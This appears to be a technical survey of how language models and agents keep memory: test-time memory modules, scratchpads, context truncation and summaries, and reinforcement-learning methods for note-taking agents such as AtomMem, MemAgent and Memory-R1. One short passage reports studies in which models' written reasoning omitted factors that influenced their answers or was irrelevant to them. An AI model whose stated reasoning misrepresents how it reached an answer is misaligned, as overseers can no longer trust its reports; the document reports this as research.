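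Before the model goes into use, it learns by ordinary backpropagation how to produce keys and values and how to set α, η and θ. Afterwards the memory updates itself by the formula, so the model never chooses a write as an action. Behrouz and colleagues report that the model outperforms other compressed-memory designs and can search texts of more than two million tokens. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the model from its description and found that its memory consistently helped, but that the model did not always beat established methods. They attribute the weaker results to the way it cuts text into chunks.

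Pan and Behrouz (2026), in *Titan-Llama*, added such memories to an existing language model without changing its original weights. They restricted attention in the first four layers to short blocks of text and used the memories for the rest of the text. On texts of 32,000 tokens, twice the longest used in training, the model found a single hidden fact 78.7% of the time, compared with 99.3% for full attention and 0% for short blocks alone. When it had to answer several queries about the same text, it scored 34.5%, compared with 83.5% for full attention. But each new token took about 31% less time on average than with full attention. *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (2026), a correction to an earlier paper, also confirms that compressed memories have trouble with exact recall.

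Even with a gradient, a model learns to keep a fact only if keeping it reduces the training error. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, and a fact from thousands of tokens ago seldom helps with that. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, trained models on simulated stories in which, for example, a key moves from a pantry to a bedroom. At least 4,096 tokens later, they asked where the key was and backpropagated the error in the answer to the earlier memory writes. One model trained this way scored 31.1% on a separate test of long texts, compared with 25.6% when trained on the stories alone. Another scored 22.5%, compared with 21.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Kim and Kothari caution that some of the benefit may come from practice at answering questions rather than from the delay.

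### Tool calls and shared blame

Reinforcement became the usual way to train language models to use outside tools. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the search engine is part of the environment. The model writes a query between two markers, the system adds the search results to its text, and the model continues until it gives an answer. The model is rewarded only for a correct final answer. Training skips the words from the search engine because the model did not write them. On seven sets of questions, *Search-R1* improved results by 41% for a larger model and 20% for a smaller one, relative to other ways of adding search results.

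The role a piece of text plays may matter more than where it came from. In *SSRL* (2025), the model generates its own "search results", and excluding them from the training loss still helps.

A single final reward does not show which actions led to success or failure. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines a common method in which a model attempts the same question several times, and every token in an attempt receives positive or negative credit based on how that attempt compares with the others. Suppose three attempts succeed in two turns each, with 10 tokens of tool calls per turn, and a fourth fails after four turns, with 20 per turn. The method gives each token in the successful attempts a credit of about 0.82 and each token in the failed one about −1.22. The 60 tool-call tokens in the successful attempts contribute +49, and the 80 in the failed one contribute −98. Training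 therefore discourages tool calls overall, even though three of the four attempts succeeded.

The paper proves that the total is negative whenever failed attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn. This happens easily, because models tend to try again after a call fails. In the experiments, accuracy rose, then fell below that of a model without tools, while a growing share of the calls failed to run. The paper's fix raises the credit of all tool-call tokens equally until their average is no longer negative, compares attempts that used tools with attempts that did not, and has the model practise calls from earlier successes. Average accuracy on six reasoning tests rose by 4.6 percentage points for one small model and 3.6 for another.

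*TRACER* (2026) trains agents to decide how much of each tool's output to keep, and it assigns blame differently. A neural network learns to predict how often the agent will have to call each tool again, how much text it will use and whether it will succeed. To assign blame to each tool separately, the program compares the predictions for what the agent kept with the predictions for keeping that tool's output in full.

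## In what sense is a language model's text its own memory?

A language model produces text one token at a time, and it reads all the text so far before producing each new token. The text therefore serves as an external memory, and the model needs no separate actions to write to it. Each token is a step in the task, a write to memory and part of the next observation.

### Every token is a write

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe this process as an MDP. The state is the text so far, starting with the user's prompt. The action is the next token, and the transition adds it to the end:

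sₜ₊₁ = sₜ followed by aₜ

The transition is deterministic, and the process stops when the model produces an end-of-sequence token. In the version that *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses, the last token receives the score for the whole answer and every earlier token receives zero.

The model is a memoryless policy because its output depends only on the current state, but that state contains the whole history. The cart's designer has to ask whether one bit is enough. A complete record doesn't raise that question because, as Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues point out in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), the full past trivially contains everything about it that matters.

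The drawback is that the text grows at every step, because the model cannot erase anything. The one-bit cart has six combinations of observation and memory, and it returns to them repeatedly. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write 10⁵⁰ different texts in ten steps, so it is almost never in the same state twice and has to generalise from similar ones.

### Carrying the one

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained language models to write out the steps of a calculation before the answer, in text they called a scratchpad. In their format, 478 + 356 looks like this, with C for the carry:

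| Line | What the model writes | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 7 8 + 3 5 6, C: 0 | Copies the problem |
| 2 | 4 7 + 3 5, 4 C: 1 | 8 + 6 + 0 = 14 |
| 3 | 4 + 3, 3 4 C: 1 | 7 + 5 + 1 = 13 |
| 4 | , 8 3 4 C: 0 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 |

To write line 3, the model has to read back the 1 at the end of line 2. This carry does the same job as the cart's bit, and each line contains everything the model needs to write the next one.

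Without a scratchpad, the model has to start with the leftmost digit of the answer, which can depend on the rightmost digits of the problem. For example, 499 + 500 is 999, but 499 + 501 is 1,000. The model would have to work out every carry before writing anything. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how long a chain of calculation it can complete in one pass, but each token it writes starts another pass that can build on earlier results. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) cites theorems by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Li and colleagues showing that writing intermediate tokens increases what a model can compute, at least for specific constructions.

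Nye and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters to add numbers with one to eight digits, then tested them on numbers with nine and ten. Models that wrote only the answer failed completely on the longer numbers, while models with a scratchpad improved with size. In another test, a much larger model correctly predicted the output of short computer programs 20% of the time when it answered directly and 41.5% of the time when it first wrote out the value of every variable after each line.

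A scratchpad helps only if the model has learned to write one. One model trained on just 374 human-written programming tasks scored 5% with a scratchpad and 10% without. Adding its own programs to the training data raised its score with a scratchpad but lowered its score without one.

Nye and colleagues also suggest that writing stops small errors from building up, because a written 1 is exactly a 1, even if it should have been a 0.

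### What the cache adds

As a transformer reads, it computes keys and values for each token, which it uses to look up earlier tokens when processing later ones. Software usually stores them in a cache to save time. The model could compute everything in the cache again from the text, so the cache isn't a second memory, even though it holds results that the model never put into words. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) rebuilt the cached keys and values of six models from the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer reads and updates, and the rebuilt values matched the originals exactly.

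For a model with fixed weights, the text determines the probabilities of the next token, so an identical copy on another computer could take over in the middle of a sentence. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word in between. This person depends completely on the whiteboard, which someone with a normal memory would use only as an aid.

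### One decision or many?

If only the model's own tokens enter the text, the environment does nothing except append them. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that this makes the decision process degenerate. The tokens spell out an answer, and the reward comes when the answer is complete. The problem then amounts to a contextual bandit, a one-step decision in which the prompt is the situation and each possible answer is a single action.

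They also object to how training assigns credit. The usual method, GRPO, gives every token in an attempt the same credit. They argue that with right-or-wrong rewards, this is close to supervised learning on filtered answers, which makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely. They compared the two methods on school mathematics and Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target.

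| Model and task | GRPO | Filtered supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, school mathematics | 82.4% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, school mathematics | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 71.4% | 65.9% |

Sharing credit equally among tokens also affects answer length. If training spreads a penalty of 1 over a wrong answer of 100 tokens, each token gets −0.01, but over 1,000 tokens each gets only −0.001, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Samineni and colleagues think this explains much of the growth in answer length during training, which other researchers had taken as a sign of better reasoning.

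Equal credit is a choice of training method, however, and doesn't follow from treating the text as the state. Rafailov and colleagues studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices between whole answers. They prove that the trained model still contains a separate credit for each token:

credit = β · log [ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ]

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the model before training and β is a constant. The credit equals the token's reward plus the change in the expected value of the text. Suppose π_ref writes the correct carry with probability 0.6 and a wrong one with 0.4, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. With β = 1, the correct carry has a credit of 0.41 and the wrong one −1.39. Treating the answer as a single action would hide the wrong carry's separate negative credit.

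The first objection also weakens once the environment does more than append tokens, for example by returning search results or deleting old text.

### Taking one's own words as evidence

A model can wrongly treat its own text as evidence. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose a box without information about where the prize is, it picks one at random. With that choice in the record, it then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is still one half.

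The expert's choice is evidence because it depended on the hidden fact θ, the location of the prize. The model's choice did not. After an action a and an observation o, the two ways of updating are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and do(a) marks an action that the model chose itself. Intervening leaves out P(a | θ), so the model learns only from the effects of its action.

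Ortega and colleagues also tried a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitating the expert pulls arm 3 first. The table shows the probability it should then give to arm 3 being the best.

| Moment | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
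| After the pull, before the result | 60% | 20% |
| After a payout | 82% | 43% |
| After no payout | 33% | 8% |

With conditioning, even a failed pull of arm 3 makes it look better, doubling its odds against any other arm, so the model can settle on a bad arm and stay there. In one run that Ortega and colleagues print, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and collected five payouts, although arm 1 was the best. The model settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs with conditioning, but was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end of all three runs with intervening.

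A language model can treat its own guesses as evidence because it learns from people who knew things that their text doesn't reveal. When a restaurant employee writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu, they probably are. If a model guesses the same sentence and then reads it back, it has learned nothing about the menu.

As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act, then training it towards what an informed expert would have done next in that situation. Existing text cannot provide this, because in it experts continue from their own words rather than the model's. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be negligible when the context reveals the hidden facts. In the addition example, both numbers are in the context, so a wrong carry is an ordinary mistake.

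### Errors that feed on themselves

A wrong carry makes the final answer wrong even if the model does every later step correctly. Errors in the text can also make later steps less reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects with a running sum. Each model had a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to a set of five-letter words. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and wrote the new total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the number correctly, even if the previous total was wrong.

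A model that got 99% of turns right would have an even chance of making no errors in 69 turns. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share, sometimes zero, were wrong, and then measured accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, but smaller models were still somewhat less accurate than at the start. All these models, including the largest, did worse as the number of errors in the history increased. Asking the models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier history helped.

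Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is learning to predict text, because text that contains mistakes is likely to contain more. In Ortega and colleagues' terms, the hidden fact would be how careful the writer is. Suppose nine writers in ten make a mistake on 1% of steps and the tenth on 30%. A reader should put the probability of a mistake on a given step at 3.9%, but after seeing one should raise it to 23% for the next step. This reasoning is sound for a stranger's text, but a model that applies it to its own text will start to make more mistakes, as a careless writer would.

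The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before each answer. Even when every earlier answer was wrong, their accuracy on turn 100 held steady. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. They also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers, and their earlier reasoning was no longer in the text.

Newer studies suggest that long records still cause problems. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) inserted blocks of text into tasks where Qwen3 models had to write down a counter and read it back at every step. The insertions harmed the counter far more than they harmed the rest of the work on each step. Newer models may also fail to notice errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could not reliably find where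 failed agent runs of 20 to 200 steps had gone wrong. They were judging existing runs, so this does not test whether their own mistakes lead them to make more.

### When the text is cut

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and long texts take a lot of compute to process. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that scratchpads can become hard to use reliably as they grow. Designers therefore delete or summarise old text, which turns the Markov decision process (MDP) into a partially observable one (POMDP).

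Suppose only "4 + 3, 3 4" survives from the addition, without the carry. The original problem could have been 478 + 356, which is 834, or 412 + 322, which is 734. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) makes the general point that a short summary is a proper state only if all histories with that summary lead to the same future.

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, trained a model to work with such cuts. Their method, Delethink, lets the model write about 8,000 tokens and then deletes everything except the question, the first 100 tokens and the last 4,000 or so. The model then writes another 4,000 tokens, and the cycle repeats. With up to five chunks, it can write 24,000 tokens while never reading much more than 8,000 at once. It receives a reward only for a correct final answer, so it has to learn to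 include whatever it will need later in the text that is kept.

At each cut, the software also has to clear the cache and reprocess the remaining text. The old keys and values came from a longer text, so they could carry information that is missing from the remaining text.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters did as well on competition mathematics when trained with Delethink as with ordinary training on uncut texts of 24,000 tokens, or slightly better. It kept improving when allowed to write up to 128,000 tokens, while the model trained the ordinary way stopped improving at around the length used in training. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with answers averaging about 95,000 tokens would take 27 months on one H100 chip with uncut text and seven months with Delethink.

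Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, compared different choices of what to carry over each time a model's text is cut. They gave a small model 64 unrelated multiplications to solve in order, cut its text every 2,048 tokens, and kept only the question and at most 256 other tokens.

| What survives each cut | Correct answers |
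|---|---|
| Everything (no cuts) | 46.9% |
| First 100 and last 156 tokens, as in Delethink | 70.7% |
| Summary by an untrained model, and last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| Last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| Summary by a trained model, and last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| Exact note of progress, and last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

The uncut text gave the worst result, although it contained the most information. Accuracy on the last few problems fell below 5%, even though they did not depend on the earlier ones, so keeping all the text in context evidently does not guarantee that a model can use it.

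The untrained summaries often left out what remained to be done. In one case, the summary read like a single complete problem, so the model solved that problem and stopped. Only 51.8% of the untrained summaries stated which problems were finished, compared with 90.0% of the trained ones.

Cao and Xie trained the summarizer without using any correct answers. They had the main model continue from the full text several times, then measured how well it predicted the same continuations from the summary. For each token, the difference is

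Δ = log P(token | summary) − log P(token | full text)

If the full text gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the summary gives it 0.4, Δ is −0.69. The summarizer's reward is higher when these losses are smaller. Weighting all tokens equally would favour copying the last few lines, so the reward gives more weight to tokens that those lines predict badly.

Cao and Xie also tested three sets of mathematics problems, each with two main models, and three kinds of puzzle with one model. The trained summaries beat uncut text in all nine comparisons, by up to 7.7 percentage points. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the model scored 41.6% with trained summaries, 37.5% with uncut text and 35.7% with Delethink. The model had often chosen its coordinate system and noted the goal positions early, and the last few thousand tokens did not mention them.

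*Reasoning Cache* (2026) also carries summaries forward, but from one attempt at the whole problem to the next. Its method did better than Delethink at every length when neither had special training, possibly because a model that reads only its latest thoughts can't get unstuck. *InftyThink+* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to use a related method.

Summaries can preserve mistakes too. When Cao and Xie tried the Reasoning Cache method on Futoshiki, a number puzzle, the model sometimes wrongly concluded that a puzzle had no solution, then read that conclusion in the summary and repeated it in later attempts. The method scored about 41%, but would have scored 49.9% if it had stopped at the first complete answer. On mathematics, though, the extra attempts raised the score from 42.9% to 52.2%.

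### How far does the answer depend on the text?

The text may carry all the information from one token to the next without making sense to a human reader. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on), each from the ones before it. The program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. The text would then read 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program would work just as well. It could also write down only every second number and recalculate the missing ones each time.

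In some experiments, language models left out factors that had influenced their answers, or ignored details of their own reasoning. Other models learned to write irrelevant reasoning and still gave correct answers. These results show that the written steps can differ from the calculation that produces the answer.

For long calculations, though, models clearly need to write something. When Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and asked for the total directly, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably handle more than six words. GPT-5, which reasoned in writing before answering, handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. These are 2025 models, and the numbers could in theory be added in parallel, so the test does not prove that every model needs written steps for this task.

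Old text often matters less. Aghajohari and colleagues tried Delethink on two larger models, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 30B, without training them for it. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, both models kept nearly all their accuracy on competition mathematics. They solved 7 × 7 crosswords about as well as they did with uncut text, but did worse on 14 × 14 crosswords, where the words already filled in may not all fit in the text kept after each cut.

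## How are language-model agents trained to keep notes and files?

A language model that runs out of room in its context can save what it needs in an external store and look it up later. To do this, it has to both write useful notes and read them. Its training text includes people's notes, lists and files, so it can write meaningful notes and use them before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning only has to improve these habits.

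### A store the model edits entry by entry

*AtomMem* (Huo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats the memory store as part of the environment. The state consists of the outside world and the contents of memory, and each action has two parts, one affecting each. Memory is empty at the start of every task. In the main tests, the model receives between one and ten questions, then reads hundreds of mostly irrelevant documents in chunks of about 4,000 tokens. It must then answer from memory alone.

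At each step, the model can give any number of commands, of four kinds:

- Create adds an entry to the store.
- Read sets a search query, and at the next step the model sees the six entries closest to it in meaning.
- Update replaces the text of an existing entry.
- Delete removes an entry.

The model also has a scratchpad, a special entry that it can rewrite and that it sees at every step without asking.

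In Toro Icarte and colleagues' definition of external memory, the agent always sees everything in its memory. An AtomMem agent sees only the scratchpad and the entries it searched for, so reading is also an action, and a bad query can miss a fact that is still in the store. Huo and colleagues chose these four commands because some sequence of them can turn any memory contents into any other. The model can therefore reach good memory contents, but it still has to be trained to do so.

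### One reward for every token

The training method is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns a reward of rᵢ at the end, its credit, called the advantage, is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of the group)

The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that AtomMem leaves out. Every token in the attempt gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a note, a search or the answer.

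Suppose the question is where a certain film's director was born. One document names the director, and a much later one gives the birthplace.

| Attempt | Saves director | Saves birthplace | Saves something irrelevant | Final search | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Good | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Good | 0 | −0.5 |
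| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Bad | 0 | −0.5 |

The note about the birthplace appears in attempts 1, 2 and 4, so its advantages add up to +0.5. The irrelevant note appears only in attempt 2 and also gets +0.5. The advantages for the note about the director add up to zero, although no attempt could have succeeded without it. In attempt 4, both notes were right and only the search was wrong, but all three get the same negative advantage.

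Over many groups, the irrelevant note would appear in failures about as often as in successes, so its credit would average roughly zero. Like REINFORCE, GRPO therefore needs many attempts. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that a more precise way of assigning credit should exist, but they know of no clear method to measure what each entry contributed.

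### What the training achieved

Huo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on sets of 200 documents and tested it on sets of 200 and 800. They also trained and tested it on web research. The table shows percentage scores for the same base model with different kinds of memory. The document scores are averages over three collections of questions.

| Memory | 200 documents | 800 documents | GAIA (web) | WebWalkerQA (web) | Average of all eight tests |
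|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtomMem | 66.8 | 61.3 | 37.4 | 48.7 | 58.8 |
| AtomMem without reinforcement learning | 55.5 | 51.7 | 35.2 | 45.6 | 50.3 |
| MemAgent | 65.7 | 57.8 | 33.0 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| Full text in context | 54.0 | 51.0 | 23.3 | 29.5 | 46.0 |

Even without reinforcement learning, the model scored higher with the store than with the full text in its context. Training added 8.5 points. MemAgent, an earlier system that rewrites a single summary, scored slightly lower with 200 documents and fell further behind with 800, but it scored higher on WebWalkerQA. It was also faster, taking 50 seconds per task compared with 98.

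During training on the document tasks, the model searched less and created, updated and deleted entries more. It had been instructed to update entries more often and to delete duplicates, though Huo and colleagues present the change as a strategy that the model discovered. Scores fell by 5 to 7 points when the model could not update entries. Removing deletion lowered scores by at most 1.3 points, probably because the facts in these tests never conflict or go out of date.

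In another experiment, Huo and colleagues limited the store to 20 entries and discarded anything the model tried to save beyond that. The model almost stopped searching. They think so much useful information was lost early on that searches found nothing, so the model learned not to search. Searching recovered slightly near the end of training, when the store held better entries. This is another example of the signpost problem, in which reading notes doesn't help until the notes are good. The same problem may explain why a version with a store but no scratchpad gained little from training, since it could use a saved fact only by searching for it later.

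### Rewriting the whole memory

The model in *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reads a document 5,000 tokens at a time. After each chunk, it writes a new memory of up to 1,024 tokens, which replaces the old one. The model always has its whole memory in context, so it never has to search, but it must copy everything it keeps into each new version. A text of 3.5 million tokens requires about 700 rewrites.

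After reinforcement learning, MemAgent's model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, answered 81% of questions correctly on texts of 7,000 tokens and 72% on texts of 3.5 million. A version of Qwen2.5-7B built for very long contexts fell from 62% at 7,000 tokens to zero at 896,000. MemAgent's accuracy also dropped substantially on longer texts when its model had instructions but no training. The trained model did about as well when one important fact came at the very start of the text and another at the very end, so it had evidently learned to carry facts through many rewrites of its notes. Training rewarded only the final answer and gave every rewrite the same advantage.

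*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) combines the notes with the model's reasoning. On each turn, the model writes an "internal state" that sums up what it knows and plans the next step, and either searches or answers. The software then deletes the older states and search results. Zhou and colleagues trained the model with PPO, which uses a second network to estimate the expected reward at each token, so tokens in the same attempt can receive different amounts of credit.

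A 7-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of questions was tested on sets of up to 16. On sets of 16, it answered only 1.97 questions correctly on average, compared with 0.57 for a model twice its size without this training. Its context peaked at about 1,040 tokens, compared with 3,840 for the larger model. It got hardly more answers right on sets of 16 than on sets of eight, where it averaged 1.87. Part of the reason may be that the model had at most 20 turns, and many of the questions need more than one search.

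### Credit for a single write

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests one write at a time in a system that keeps notes on long conversations. For each new piece of information, a model called the memory manager adds, updates or deletes an entry, or does nothing. In one example, a user mentions adopting a dog named Buddy and later mentions adopting another named Scout. An untrained manager took the second statement as a contradiction and deleted the entry about Buddy, while a trained one updated the entry to include both dogs.

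During GRPO training, the manager tries several operations on the same memory. A second model with fixed weights then answers a question using each resulting version, and a correct answer earns a reward. Because the starting memory is the same, differences in reward come from the operation or from chance in the answer, not from earlier notes. In the film example, this comparison would show directly that saving the birthplace helps and saving the irrelevant note doesn't. However, each training example needs a question for which the new information matters. The second model also answers right after the operation, so the reward doesn't reflect whether later edits spoil the entry.

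Yan and colleagues trained the system on only 152 questions. They tested it on LoCoMo, a set of questions about conversations of around 600 turns, and used another language model to judge the answers.

| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, with similar operations but no training | 45.7 | 53.3 |
| Imitating examples written by GPT-5 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| Memory-R1 with GRPO | 62.7 | 61.5 |

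With Qwen, reinforcement learning scored only 0.4 points higher than imitation according to the judge, though it led more clearly, 43.1 to 39.5, on word overlap with the correct answers. Training with either method therefore produced most of the gain over Mem0.

The AgeMem system, described in *Agentic Memory* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), rewards good memory directly. The model can add, update and delete entries in a store, retrieve entries into its context, and summarise or filter out parts of the context. Each training attempt has three stages. First, the model is given some facts in casual conversation and may save them. The software then clears the context but keeps the store, and the model has to deal with irrelevant messages. Finally, the model receives a question that depends on the facts from the first stage. Training applies the final advantage to every step in all three stages.

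The reward depends on the answer, on how well the model managed its context, and on the quality and upkeep of its stored entries. Like Demir's bonus for saving rare observations, this gives the model some guidance beyond the final result. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.544 on questions from HotpotQA with the full reward, compared with 0.509 when the reward depended only on the answer. The model also began to update and delete entries, which it had never done before training. But training directly rewards meaningful updates and deletions, so this is weak evidence that they help with the task.

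Yu and colleagues trained AgeMem only on HotpotQA but also tested it on household tasks, simulated science experiments and other problems. Across five sets of tasks, it averaged 42.0 with Qwen2.5-7B and 54.3 with Qwen3-4B. Without reinforcement learning, it averaged 33.4 and 45.6 with the same tools.

*MemPO* (2026) also assigns separate credit to the contents of memory, and criticises MEM1 for having no explicit goal for its memory. *Memory-R2* (2026) deals with attempts that run over several sessions. Once two attempts have saved different notes, comparing what they do next is unfair. Suppose a careful write leads to success 90% of the time after a good first session and 30% after a bad one, while the rates for a careless write are 80% and 20%. A careless write after a good session (80%) then usually looks better than a careful one after a bad session (30%). According to *Visual Causal-chain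 Bookmarking* (2026), the method in *Memory-R2* compares whole attempts and also restarts some of them from the same intermediate memory.

| System | What the model can change | How a write earns credit | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtomMem | Separate entries and a scratchpad | Final reward, shared equally | Qwen3-8B |
| MemAgent | One summary, rewritten after each chunk | Final reward, shared equally | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B |
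| MEM1 | One summary, mixed with reasoning | Final reward, with estimates for each token | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Memory-R1 | One operation for each new piece of information | Reward compared with other operations on the same memory | LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B to 14B |
| AgeMem | Separate entries and the context itself | Final reward and marks for memory quality, shared equally | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B |

The published scores don't show which of these designs is best. AtomMem scored 77.8 on HotpotQA and AgeMem 55.5, for example, but AtomMem used a larger model, AgeMem was graded by a language model, and the two had to find the facts in different kinds of material. The comparison of AtomMem with MemAgent is more informative because both used the same base model and training settings.

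### Training on text that has changed

Deleting or replacing text causes a problem for training. Training software normally takes the finished text of an attempt and computes, in one pass, the probability the model assigns to each token given all the text before it. This is valid if the text only grows, because the text before each token is then the same text the model saw when it wrote that token. *Context Language Models* (2026) points out that after an edit, the final text may no longer contain what the model saw when it acted.

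Suppose a model reads that the director was born in Lyon, writes "Lyon" in its notes with a probability of 0.9, and then deletes the page. In the final text, the note remains but the evidence for it doesn't, and the model might give "Lyon" a probability of only 0.01. PPO and GRPO multiply each token's advantage by the ratio

ρ = (probability under the current model) / (probability when the model wrote the token)

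Before the first update, the two models are identical, so the ratio should be 1. With the edited text, it is 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011. The update would also train the model to make things up, because it would push the model towards writing "Lyon" without having read it anywhere.

The usual solution is to cut the record at every edit. *Memory as Action* (2025) divides an attempt with K edits into K + 1 segments, each starting with the context as it stood when the segment began. *ContextPilot* (2026) does the same and masks repeated text so that training doesn't count the same action more than once. In *Context Language Models*, every segment receives the advantage of the final result, much as every rewrite does in MemAgent. *Editing as Language* (2026) cuts its training examples the same way but doesn't use reinforcement learning. Its model imitates a teacher's edits and also learns from stretches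 where the teacher left the context unchanged.

MEM1 keeps each attempt as a single sequence, which avoids processing shared text several times. It uses a mask to stop each token from attending to text that was no longer in the context when the model wrote that token. However, the internal representation of a surviving note can still contain information from deleted text. Delethink avoids this problem by clearing the cache.

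Reprocessing the text after an edit can also take more computation than the edit saves. *Context Language Models* therefore measures efficiency by total computation, including reprocessing, rather than by the length of the text.

Saving notes in a file doesn't change anything already in the context. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), a model creates, revises and searches ordinary files in a workspace, using the same commands as a coding agent. It trains with PPO in four environments at once and is rewarded only for completing the task. A four-billion-parameter model trained this way had a higher average success rate than systems with special memory tools or learned summaries. The paper attributes this to the base model's existing bias toward file operations, measured by the probability the model assigned to different memory actions before training. The largest model trained had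 nine billion parameters, and much larger models may depend less on the form of the memory.

### Notes that outlast the task

That workspace lasts for one task, and AtomMem likewise empties its store before each new task, so any effect a note has comes before the reward. If the store carries over, a note written at the end of one task can help only with later tasks. GRPO with a separate reward for each task would still score the note by the reward for the task in which the model wrote it. A useful warning written after a failure would get a negative advantage, making the model less likely to write such warnings.

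Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied persistent memory in *Memory as a Controlled Process*. Their system, MemCon, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small controller, a table of values. The memory software saves each finished task automatically. The controller decides how much to retrieve, whether to supply a plan that worked before, and when to merge or remove old entries. It bases these decisions on a rough description of the situation, including how full the memory is and whether the agent is repeating itself.

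After each task, the controller updates its value for every decision it made:

Q ← Q + α · (γᵏ · r − Q)

where r is the task's reward, k is the number of decisions that came afterwards, and α sets the speed of learning. A success earns 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for speed, and a failure earns −0.5. If a task succeeds in half the allowed time after ten decisions, r is 1.15. With γ = 0.9, the last decision gets a return of 1.15 and the first only 0.45, even if the first mattered most.

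Jiang and colleagues tested MemCon on six sets of tasks in three agent frameworks. With GPT-4.1-mini, the average success rate with MemCon was 42.6% to 43.7%, compared with 39.0% to 40.8% for the same memory with fixed settings. With the newer GPT-6 Luna, it was 69.3% to 71.0%, compared with 59.9% to 65.1%. These results come from single runs. When they repeated some of the GPT-4.1-mini tests five times, the gains on household tasks and science experiments held up, but the gain on GAIA could have been due to chance.

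The update rule gives no credit for benefits in later tasks, although these are the main reason to tidy a memory. To see how much this mattered, Jiang and colleagues ran a series of 400 tasks and added a version that also credited tidying for its benefits in later tasks.

| Version | Success in tasks 1–100 | Success in tasks 301–400 | All 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 44% | 45% | 46.0% |
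| Controller that never tidies | 47% | 56% | 53.8% |
| Controller that can tidy | 46% | 64% | 56.8% |
| The same, with credit from later tasks | 46% | 65% | 57.3% |

Tidying made no difference at first but added eight points by the end. Crediting it for later successes added only half a point overall, or about two tasks out of 400. Perhaps tidying also helped with the current task, so the ordinary reward was enough to encourage it. Merging notes isn't always safe, though. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that had to keep consolidating their memories did worse than agents that could leave them unchanged.

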